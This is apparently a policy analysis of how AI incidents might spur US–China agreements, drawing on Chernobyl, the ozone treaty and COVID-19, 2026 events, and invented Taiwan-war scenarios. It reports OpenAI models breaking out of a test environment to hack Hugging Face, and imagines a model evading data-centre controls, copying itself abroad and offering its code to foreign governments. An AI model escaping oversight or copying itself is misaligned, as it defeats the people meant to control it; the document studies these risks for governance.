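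Chernobyl met all five conditions, but the negotiators did not need complete attribution. They only needed to know where the radiation had come from, and they finished their drafts ten days before Soviet scientists gave their full account of the accident in Vienna. An AI alert line might also need only partial answers. Qi Haotian, writing in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, suggests that the two governments exchange basic facts during an incident, including when it happened, which sector it affected, how confident they are about its source and what they have done to contain it. Qi wants them to use the line to establish whether an anomaly is real and spreading, and to leave blame for later.

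The Chernobyl conventions also required little of governments. They set no limits on reactors, created no inspections, and left countries free to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The conventions were the fastest success among these cases, but they are a precedent for an alert line that need not cover military accidents, and a much weaker one for rules on military AI or limits on AI training.

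### Ozone and COVID-19

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty came soon after the discovery of the ozone hole, but the timing alone does not show that the discovery produced it.

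The discovery of the ozone hole probably increased public pressure for the Montreal Protocol, but the negotiators acted on a 13-year-old theory that CFCs deplete ozone. Governments had already signed a general ozone convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole, and researchers announced the strongest evidence against CFCs about two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the hole had not driven the talks.

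Substitutes for CFCs were not fully ready either, and for many uses there were none on the market. But DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to be able to develop them if a treaty made them profitable, and that was enough for it to support international limits in 1986. It only promised to stop making CFCs in 1988. For AI, this suggests that governments could agree to limit training before anyone had perfected a way to monitor it, provided that companies expected to do well under the limit. It does not suggest that a sudden scare could replace years of preparation.

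COVID-19 harmed every country and did far more damage than Chernobyl, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed to handle such outbreaks. Yet WHO members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. The agreement gives the WHO no enforcement power, and governments could not sign it until members settled an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. The United States had pulled out of the negotiations in January 2025.

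The COVID-19 pandemic is the most relevant of the four cases because it involved the US and China. It made their relationship worse, and they disagreed about who was responsible. Trump blamed China, while a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Governments still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

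Governments had also already agreed, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, to report such events to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing them. But the WHO's office in China learned of the first Covid-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) argues that the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis is the wrong model for AI, because nuclear weapons belong to a few states while AI models spread widely. That may be true, but Washington and Beijing have a worse record on pathogens than Washington and Moscow had on missiles during the Cold War.

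Four cases are too few to establish that the five conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can show at most four of those combinations. The cases are also famous and often cited in debates about AI, so they leave out scares that met every condition and still produced no agreement. Political alignment is especially easy to find once a treaty exists. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was there to respond, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. One explanation is that the Chernobyl conventions were already in force and left less to agree on. The conditions are reasonable questions to ask about a scare, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of an agreement.

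### How alarm over Mythos helped restart AI talks

In spring 2026 the American AI company Anthropic revealed a model called Claude Mythos that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners and security researchers, because most of the affected software was still unpatched. Mythos had not caused an accident, but it frightened officials because of what someone could do with it.

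Bessent was among the most worried. After meeting the heads of large American banks, he privately recommended that the government review new models before release, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published by the Los Angeles Times in the week of Trump's visit to Beijing. On 24 April a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda for that visit. Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 6 May that Bessent was leading the American side and that Beijing had not yet named anyone. Trump and Xi met on 14 May and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI.

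Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos had prompted the discussions. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks but found them not particularly interested. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he added. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) both cited the new models as a reason for the two governments to talk.

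This is fairly good evidence that Mythos mattered in Washington. As with the Moscow hotline, the same government was cool towards an idea before the scare and keen on it soon afterwards, and the idea addressed the problem that had alarmed it. However, the officials spoke to the Los Angeles Times anonymously, and Sullivan had a long-standing interest in the talks. He had already called for senior officials to resume them in January, before the Mythos scare, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026).

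The evidence is weaker for Beijing. On 7 May the foreign ministry said it had no information about AI talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article published after the summit, describes an essay from a leading Chinese foreign policy institute that used Mythos as an example of rapidly advancing AI. But it also shows that Chinese experts already wanted talks earlier in the year. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Despair at falling behind differs from fear of an accident and could lead to a build-up.

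Trump and Xi would also have met without Mythos. They had trade to discuss, and Xiao and colleagues note that both governments had already promised to pursue cooperation on AI after the two leaders met in Busan in October 2025. Chips may also have helped. While the leaders were in Beijing, the US government cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals.

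Bessent gave another explanation for the talks, telling CNBC that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were leading. Some Chinese observers believe almost the opposite, that Washington seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Their view appears in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial US–China exchanges on AI. Both explanations give fear a smaller role than the catalyst thesis does.

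Geopolitechs also describes how Mythos could have given Washington more reason to want China's cooperation. American officials expected Chinese companies to build similar models within months. If the United States restricted such models and China did not, criminals and terrorists could get the same abilities from a Chinese supplier. The United States would also lose time by reviewing its own models unless China did the same. Bessent described the planned talks as a way to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This shared interest would be much weaker in a war over Taiwan, because each government would want to use the same hacking tools against the other.

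Mythos most likely moved AI up the agenda for the May summit and may have turned a vague promise into a dialogue. But an agreement to talk is a modest result. Sullivan writes that the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, although it is hard to imagine a reasonable person opposing it. Bessent expected the talks to begin within eight weeks of the summit, but they did not start until September.

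### The July incident and the September channel

By September there had been another scare. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. This was loss of control in a real system. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese open model helped with the defence.

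The July incident may explain the AI incident channel better than Mythos does. Bessent's early statements were about criminals getting hold of powerful models, whereas the channel he proposed in September was for reporting incidents. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published six days before his proposal, reported that fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit. But the idea of a channel predates the incident. A senior American official had told reporters before the May summit that the White House wanted a channel for AI, and Xi had seemed serious about one as early as 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. The incident probably influenced what the channel would be for.

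Other business again made an agreement easier. At the September summit the two governments extended their trade truce by two months, and China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, the Associated Press reported. They also discussed rare earths and Iran. An alert line required little of either government and gave both leaders something to announce. Expectations for the talks had been low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, as predicting that a first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

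The scares did not persuade Trump to accept limits on AI development. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the private talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Some advocates of dialogue would not have asked for limits anyway. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and policy on open models.

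### AI targeting in the Iran war, and a pause at OpenAI

The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 showed the world military AI in use on a large scale. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, software that combines surveillance data and helps officers identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Chinese officers will have seen from this what such a system could do in the Taiwan Strait.

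The Iran war did not lead to any US–China agreement on targeting software. The closest is the spoken understanding that Bessent described in November, on keeping humans involved in military decisions. It might have been a late response to Iran, but it could equally have grown out of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. China was not fighting in Iran and its forces were not targeted, so it had less reason to demand safeguards than to build a similar system.

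It is also hard to find a well-documented case of a strike in Iran that went wrong because of the software. Such a case would be hard to prove because an old map, a careless analyst or a hurried commander could produce the same result. Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that helped select targets in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to check its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the system reflected how much uncertainty human commanders were willing to accept. People can also blame a machine that worked correctly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading under extreme stress.

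In September 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause became public only as the Washington summit ended, too late to have led to the incident channel.

### Which condition was missing

The table shows how far each of the four AI events met the five conditions for a US–China agreement. The "partly" ratings involve a good deal of judgement, especially in the column on political alignment.

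| Event | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Ready solution | US–China result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, spring 2026 | No, the 2024 talks had lapsed | Yes | No, only a threat | Partly | Yes, for talks or an alert line | Probably helped start the AI dialogue |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partly, a dialogue agreed but not begun | Yes | No known harm in China | Partly | Yes, for an alert line | May have shaped the incident channel |
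| AI targeting in the Iran war | No | No | Not between the US and China | No | No | None clearly connected |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Partly, a new channel without working rules | Yes | No known harm in China | Partly | Partly | None clearly connected |

Harm across borders was the factor most often missing. None of the four events is known to have seriously harmed both countries, or one country through the other's AI. But Mythos seems to have helped bring about talks, so the prospect of harm may be enough for an agreement that requires little of either country. The ozone negotiators also acted mainly on predicted harm, though they took much longer.

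None of the AI scares had a strong institution to investigate it either. Yang describes the September channel as, for now, an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng without a standing body of technical experts. After Chernobyl, the IAEA could call on specialists from both Cold War blocs. If a Chinese AI system damaged an American port today, Washington and Beijing would have no comparable experts to examine the evidence.

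A war over Taiwan would very probably cause the harm that these events did not, but it would also make the other conditions for an agreement harder to meet. Each military would hide the records that could show whether a machine had failed, and Beijing, which has often stopped answering calls during disputes over Taiwan, might stop using the channel. Even the most harmful wartime scare could therefore do less to bring about an agreement than Mythos, which had done no known damage when Trump and Xi met in May.

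## Which AI near misses in a Taiwan war would help agreement and which would hurt it

The effect of an AI scare in a Taiwan war would depend on what went wrong and how each government understood it. A false missile alarm that frightened both leaders might bring them closer to an agreement, but a drone attack that killed a hundred sailors would probably end any talks. The five conditions that seem to have mattered in peacetime need adapting for wartime, because the two governments would already be enemies and each would suspect the other of causing the scare on purpose.

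### Six tests

A wartime scare seems most likely to help agreement if it passes six tests:

1. Both leaderships learn of it. The near misses of 1962 that stayed hidden from Washington could not influence what it signed in 1963.
2. Both read it as a malfunction. A government that sees an order behind an attack will want revenge or better defences.
3. It endangered both sides. Otherwise only one of them needs the remedy.
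4. The losses are small enough to forgive. Washington and Beijing kept talking after the naval encounters of 2009–14, in which nobody died, but not after the fatal accidents of 1999 and 2001.
5. It looks like luck. In experiments, people who took a near miss as a sign that they were safe became less careful.
6. A matching remedy is at hand, such as a draft agreement or an existing arrangement that the two sides could extend.

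These tests are inferences from past cases and experiments, and nobody has tried them on a wartime AI incident. Some of them conflict. For example, a scare without casualties is easy to forgive but also easy to hide or forget. The tests are probably not equally important. If one side believes the other meant to attack, a finished draft agreement will hardly matter, while the lack of a draft may only delay an agreement. The six scenarios below are invented, and the reactions in Washington and Beijing are inferred from the two governments' past behavior.

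### A weapon that fires without orders

Suppose Chinese forces are blockading Taiwan and American warships are escorting merchant ships through. Chinese jamming cuts the link between an American uncrewed boat and its operators. The boat's software takes over, treats an approaching Chinese coastguard ship as an attacker and fires a missile, which wrecks the ship's empty helicopter hangar and injures two people.

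Washington would soon know from its own records that nobody had given the order, but Beijing would have to rely on Washington's word. Beijing might blame Washington whether or not it believed this, since Chinese officers have argued that the Americans are at fault for any collision near China's coast. American officers would reply that Chinese jamming had caused the failure.

An AI near miss that only destroys machines may do little for agreement. One in which people nearly died would be more useful, and both governments could probably forgive an incident that injured two people. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy submersible drone that December. Leys also describes a scenario in which an American drone rams a Chinese one over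 the South China Sea to protect a crewed fighter. Because no pilot dies, the two governments are less likely to escalate, but both send more drones.

A weapon that its operators cannot reach could do the most diplomatic damage just after a ceasefire. Leys imagines a war in which the United States sends out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and the two sides then destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that is out of contact and still following its original orders sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles, so China breaks off the talks.

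### The proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement

Specialists have already outlined an agreement suited to incidents like the one with the uncrewed boat. In a 2021 paper for CNAS, an American think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement as a preliminary idea for further study. Their main model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. They also drew on maritime prize law, which set rules for which vessels warships and privateers could attack and how they had to treat the crews. Captains at sea, like autonomous weapons, had to act for long periods without instructions.

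The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet another country's forces. One possible rule is a "shoot-second" posture, under which an autonomous weapon fires only if someone fires at it first. Governments could also tell each other when they deploy such systems in disputed areas, and their militaries could consult about incidents, perhaps over a hotline. The paper separately discusses the related measures of visible or electronic markings that show how autonomous a machine is and areas that autonomous weapons may not enter. Kahn argues in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* that an agreement should also establish who is responsible for an incident and how to handle a skirmish.

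Older rules on military encounters leave a gap for uncrewed craft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) says these actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The US–China rules of 2014 may have the same gap, because their definition of a military vessel seems to exclude uncrewed ones, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, Founders Pledge's account of a CNAS workshop that the charity helped fund.

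Each side could check the other's compliance with the proposal without inspectors, since it can observe how a drone behaves without seeing its code. The workshop went further and treated all uncrewed systems alike, because an observer cannot tell whether a drone has a remote pilot, and many piloted drones will switch to their own software when the enemy jams them. Under a shoot-second rule for every uncrewed weapon, the two sides would only need to know who fired first. Even that could be hard to establish in a crowded strait, and they might disagree about whether jamming counts as an attack.

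The proposal suits a standoff or a quarantine better than open war, in which neither navy would want its drones to wait for the enemy's first shot. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that such an agreement "would function best in peacetime". According to the CNAS paper, submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so governments abandoned the rules and let their submarines sink ships without restriction.

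However, countries sometimes follow agreed rules even when their soldiers clash. When Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Himalayas in 2020, both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005. CNAS judges that this probably kept the death toll down. But those soldiers were fighting over a remote border, and neither government wanted a war.

The most realistic wartime use may be in a ceasefire, which goes beyond what Horowitz and Scharre proposed. Each side could list the autonomous weapons it cannot recall, say roughly where they are and when they will run out of power, and keep its own ships away until then. The general idea has drawn some Chinese interest. In 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for US–China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and gave the 1972 agreement as an example.

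### Why a claim of malfunction is hard to believe

After an attack that no one ordered, the government responsible has to decide whether to admit the failure. Admitting it could prevent retaliation but also gives the enemy useful information. If Beijing learned that jamming makes American boats fire at the wrong targets, it could jam them near neutral ships. Commanders would therefore have military as well as personal reasons to keep quiet.

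A government can also falsely blame a machine. It could order a limited attack to test the enemy's defences and then announce a software fault. The more readily the other side forgives malfunctions, the more tempting this becomes, and each lie makes honest claims harder to believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington thinks a Chinese attack is equally likely to have been a malfunction or deliberate. Beijing would announce a malfunction after 90 percent of real ones and after 60 percent of deliberate attacks. Its announcement would then raise the probability of a malfunction only to

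0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent.

If fear of exposure cut false claims to 10 percent, the same announcement would raise the probability to 90 percent. The size of the increase depends on how much harder the claim is for a liar to make than for someone telling the truth.

Evidence could help, but each obvious source has a weakness. A Pentagon advisory board has suggested fitting autonomous weapons with a "black box" that records why they acted. But the war in Leys's ceasefire scenario begins with a clash that destroys both an American drone and a Chinese air-defence system, along with their records. Sharing any records that survived might reveal how the weapon chooses targets, and the enemy could suspect they were forged. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, warn that realistic fake media are weakening the shared facts on which crisis communication depends.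 Their paper covers smaller wars that draw in great powers, but faked recordings would do the same damage in a war between those powers.

A technique from computer security could deal with part of the forgery problem. Each military could regularly send the other a digital fingerprint of its weapons' logs, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents. After an incident, it would release the relevant log, and the other side could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it since. This would not prove that the log was originally accurate, or rule out that an officer had given the order by another route. If a hacker caused the failure, even a genuine log might lead the other side to blame the wrong party.

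Governments sometimes accept a doubtful explanation to avoid a war. Leys describes a case in which a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet and Russia claims a malfunction that nobody can check. Washington uses the claim to justify seeking inspections of the system or the withdrawal of nearby batteries instead of taking military action, since "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb". A similarly doubtful claim might let Xi and an American president sign rules on autonomous weapons without either admitting fault.

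A machine error gives leaders who want to compromise an excuse, but the public would have to accept it. In 1999 few people in China believed that the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a mistake. Leys cites a study in which people held leaders no less responsible when an autonomous weapon had caused the harm. A machine error probably does little to persuade leaders who do not want to compromise.

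### Whether the AI incident channel could carry proof

The AI incident channel could carry a claim of malfunction, and perhaps a fingerprint or a short log, but recipients might not act on the message in time. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations published before the September agreement, found existing lines between the two countries lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The new channel would need all four in a war. Its staff would have to reach the commanders in the strait within minutes, understand what the software had done, know what to send, and still have a working connection after attacks on satellites and cables.

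Neither government has said publicly that the channel will meet these requirements, and economic officials led the talks that created it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, would leave military AI in the physical world to adapted versions of existing defence channels, including the defence hotline and the maritime safety meetings. The message would then reach the right officials, but China has often suspended or ignored these contacts in disputes over Taiwan. The proposal also includes a joint review after an incident, which would be a more natural setting for presenting proof than an urgent call.

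The two sides would also have to agree in advance what counts as an incident. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a threshold for international action is useful only if it is clear who has which data at each stage. In a war, the side whose weapon failed would hold nearly all the data in the first hour, while the other side was deciding whether to retaliate.

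A warning sent before any harm would be easier to believe than an explanation afterwards. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does is unintended. The message would be more convincing if it gave the drone's position and invited Chinese forces to shoot it down, because a government planning an attack would not want to sacrifice its weapon. The channel could carry such a message quite well if someone in Beijing answered.

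### A false missile warning

In the second scenario, China's early-warning system uses AI to combine satellite and radar data. During a standoff, it reports American missiles heading for bases in western China. The duty officer doubts the report and waits, and no missiles arrive. Meanwhile, American satellites have detected Chinese missile crews preparing to launch, so each side has had good reason to fear a nuclear attack.

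The closest precedent is from September 1983, when a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be an error. That system did not use machine learning. Horowitz explains that AI could bring new errors because an algorithm has to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones, and because an enemy might deceive its sensors or hack it. An officer who trusted the system too much might not question a false alarm the way Petrov did.

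Petrov's false alarm led to no agreement because the outside world heard of it only after the Cold War. Secrecy is the greatest obstacle in this scenario too. Beijing would not want to admit that its warning system was unreliable, since Washington could exploit the weakness. Chinese leaders might also tell themselves that human supervision had worked, and so see less need for an agreement. The false alarm would help agreement only if Washington noticed something, as its satellites do in this scenario, and asked Beijing about it.

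If both leaders did learn the truth, this event would pass more of the tests than any other. Nobody would have died, both countries could have been destroyed, and the absence of missiles would show that the warning was false. Remedies are also readily available. The two governments could extend their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to warning systems, or promise to notify each other of missile launches, as Washington and Moscow have done since 1988. Bessent has already said he expects the AI dialogue to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

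The main danger is that the next officer who sees a false alarm will believe it. Even a harmless alarm could damage diplomacy if Beijing decided that American hackers had planted it. China might then disperse its missiles or prepare to launch them sooner. China could also fix the fault alone. Horowitz notes that early accidents can turn a bureaucracy against a new technology, and if China's generals quietly removed AI from the warning system, everyone would be safer without an agreement.

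### A cyber agent that spreads to both sides

Next, a Chinese military unit releases an AI agent to disrupt American ports that supply the war. The agent moves between networks on its own and goes much further than its operators intended. It stops freight railways in California and then, through a shared supplier, in Guangdong.

Both governments would see the damage and have an interest in stopping it. But because this was an attack that went too far, an honest explanation would require Beijing to admit that it had targeted the ports and to describe a tool it might want to use again. American specialists could use that description to find other Chinese agents in American networks. The natural first step is a narrow exchange of whatever each side needs to recognise and stop the agent, perhaps followed by a rule against releasing agents that copy themselves. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel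 on AI Incidents* lists a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries among the emergencies that call for a channel between the two governments.

History gives little reason for optimism. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Moscow denied responsibility. The United States responded with sanctions and later criminal charges rather than a treaty. In a Taiwan war, Washington might well respond with a cyberattack, especially if it thought the damage in Guangdong was a cover story.

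### A model that escapes during the war

In the fourth scenario, an American company is adapting its newest model for military planning. The model gets around the controls in its data centre and copies itself onto rented computers in several countries, including China. The company finds out after two days.

A model's escape would be the clearest case of loss of control and the event most relevant to limits on training, but it is also among the least likely to lead to such limits in wartime. The company and the Pentagon would want to keep it secret. If Chinese engineers found copies of the model first, Beijing might suspect a cyberattack or see a chance to study its enemy's best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a more troubling possibility, in which a highly capable AI system offers its code to foreign governments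 that hope to gain power from it. The enemy would then have a reason to protect the escaped model.

War also makes an escape more likely and harder to deal with. Kempkey and colleagues argue that wartime pressure can lead governments to deploy systems they have not made safe. They also expect it to be hard to notice that a system is out of control, find out what caused its behaviour, and intervene. This part of their analysis, which they call the most speculative, concerns smaller wars, as does their point about fake media. The pressure would presumably be greater in a war between the countries that lead in AI.

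The useful agreement here would require each government to report an escaped model, help shut down copies on its territory and promise not to use them. Only the promise would be hard to check, but it matters most to the country that lost the model. Neither government has proposed such terms. After a bad enough escape, they might discuss verified limits on training, but Washington could just as easily put its laboratories under military guard and tell Beijing less than before.

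Agreement would be more likely if the model belonged to a third country. A scenario in Lawfare describes an AI system from a foreign laboratory that starts making money on stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure, leaving the United States and China only minutes to respond together. Neither would have to admit fault or reveal a secret, so they might cooperate even during a blockade.

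### A biological attack by a third party

Suppose police in Singapore arrest members of an extremist group who released a pathogen at the port. The group planned the attack with help from two AI models, one American and one Chinese. Doctors contain the outbreak after a dozen people fall ill.

Here the attack is deliberate, so the second test becomes whether each government believes that the other had nothing to do with it. If both do, the danger is clearly shared, because disease could reach both countries and both countries' companies would have work to do on their models. A natural agreement would include common standards for testing models for biological misuse, and perhaps restrictions on releasing the most capable ones for anyone to download.

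Kempkey and colleagues break down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as

attempts × chance of success × severity.

They think AI-assisted planning is likely to raise the first two, while practical obstacles still limit severity. But they say the harm could be much greater than they expect, particularly in biological attacks. A failed or small attack would therefore be a real warning of something worse.

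COVID-19 is a counterexample, because it set Washington and Beijing against each other in peacetime. During a war, some officials in each capital would suspect the other side of making a biological weapon and using extremists as cover. A forged document or video could convince the public before scientists had identified the pathogen. Singapore's evidence would therefore matter a great deal, because both governments might accept findings from a country that was fighting neither of them. They would find it much harder to treat an attack in Shanghai or Los Angeles as a common problem.

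### A sudden military advantage from AI

In the last scenario, the AI works properly. In the second month of a war, an American model finds a way to follow China's mobile missile launchers almost continuously, and Beijing learns of it from a spy. China's leaders fear that the United States could destroy most of their nuclear forces in one strike.

Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that either nuclear power would go to war over AI, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. That fear could easily be exaggerated. Horowitz notes that a launcher can move before a weapon reaches it, so knowing its position at one moment is not enough to destroy it.

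China would have a strong reason to want limits on AI, and the United States a strong reason to refuse them. In September, when the two countries were at peace, Trump had cited the American lead as a reason to refuse limits. A president might accept limits to lock in a temporary lead, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short. But Beijing denounced the 1963 test ban as an attempt to preserve a monopoly, and it would probably see such an offer the same way. It would be more likely to build more missiles, steal the model or attack the data centre that runs it.

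### How the six events compare

The table ranks the events by how likely each would be to help produce some US–China agreement on AI risk if it happened roughly as described. The order is a judgement, and the events in the middle are close. The uncrewed boat ranks above the biological attack because non-fatal encounters at sea preceded the US–China rules of 2014, whereas COVID-19 worsened relations. A few deaths or a convincing forgery could move any of the first four events to the bottom.

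| Rank | Event | Agreement it points to | Main reason for its rank | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False missile warning | Human control of warning systems, launch notices | Shared danger, no losses and remedies nearly ready, if both leaders learn of it | A nuclear launch, or suspicion of hacking |
| 2 | Weapon fires without orders | Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Visible and forgivable if nobody dies, but intent is disputed | Retaliation, or the collapse of a ceasefire |
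| 3 | Third party's biological attack | Common tests for biological misuse | Neither government has to confess, but each may suspect the other | Accusations of biological warfare |
| 4 | Cyber agent spreads to both sides | Exchange of technical warnings, limits on self-copying agents | Both suffer, but one must admit to an attack | Cyberattacks in return |
| 5 | Model escapes its developer | Duty to report and help contain escapes, possibly training limits | Secrecy, no ready remedy and a chance for the enemy to take the model | Capture of the model, more secrecy |
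| 6 | Sudden military advantage | Limits on training or military use | Only one side is afraid, and the other is winning | Faster arms race, attacks on data centres or a nuclear first strike |

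## How the length and outcome of the war would change the odds

A long war could stop AI talks for most of the years in which an agreement would be useful, and its outcome would affect which government still wanted one. The effect of a false missile alarm would also depend on whether it happened during a three-week standoff or in the second year of a war. War games and scenario studies give a rough idea of the losses, but their designers mostly wanted to study the fighting and its costs rather than later diplomacy.

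### From a standoff to a long war

A standoff would leave most of the conditions for agreement intact. Both leaders would very probably stay in office, and neither public would have a battle to avenge. Beijing might still suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended climate talks in 2022, but it would have a reason to resume quickly. Exports make up about 20 percent of China's GDP and support about 13 percent of its jobs (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Their German Marshall Fund study, *If China Attacks Taiwan*, argues in its chapter on the economy that even after a limited use of force, Beijing would need to persuade foreign customers and investors that life was returning to normal. Staffing the AI incident channel would be an easy way to do that.

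The same reasoning applies to a mild quarantine, one of the study's two main scenarios. Chinese forces try to control traffic to Taiwan's ports for several weeks, but American warships escort merchant ships through. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese personnel die, but no Americans, and the two sides agree to de-escalate. Greitens and colleagues see little political danger for China's leaders, who could hide poor results and take credit for punishing Taiwan. Foreign governments would probably lift most restrictions on Chinese business soon afterwards, and AI talks could then restart within months.

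But the scenario assumes that no Americans die. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 26 war games of a blockade, and *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) reports that casualties reached the thousands even at lower levels of escalation. In five of the games, the players could escalate as they liked. Two of these ended in general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes a 20-week game in which both sides limited where they fought, yet each lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

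A short clash could be just as deadly. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes 24 war games of a Chinese invasion. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. After losses like these, a president would find it very hard to send officials to discuss AI testing with China. A clash that ended within days might kill far fewer people, but the two sides might then return to their old arrangements, as India and Pakistan did in 2025.

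In the more severe scenario that Greitens and colleagues consider, an invasion fails after several months. The study assumes that China loses about 100,000 personnel and that 5,000 American service members and 1,000 American civilians die. The table gives the study's estimates of how likely foreign governments would be to take some of the steps that could obstruct AI talks.

| Step against China | Quarantine of several weeks | Failed invasion of several months |
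|---|---|---|
| Cut diplomatic ties | Very low | Medium |
| Withdraw officials from conferences in China | Low | High |
| Freeze Chinese leaders' assets | Very low | High |
| Ban technology cooperation | Medium | High |
| Sanction Chinese companies | Medium | High |

These ratings are one analyst's judgement, based partly on how governments treated Russia after 2022. The study predicts that trade bans would ease once the fighting stops, but that diplomatic penalties and measures against Chinese leaders would last much longer. Those could harm AI talks more than the trade bans. For example, US sanctions on China's defence minister got in the way of a meeting in 2023.

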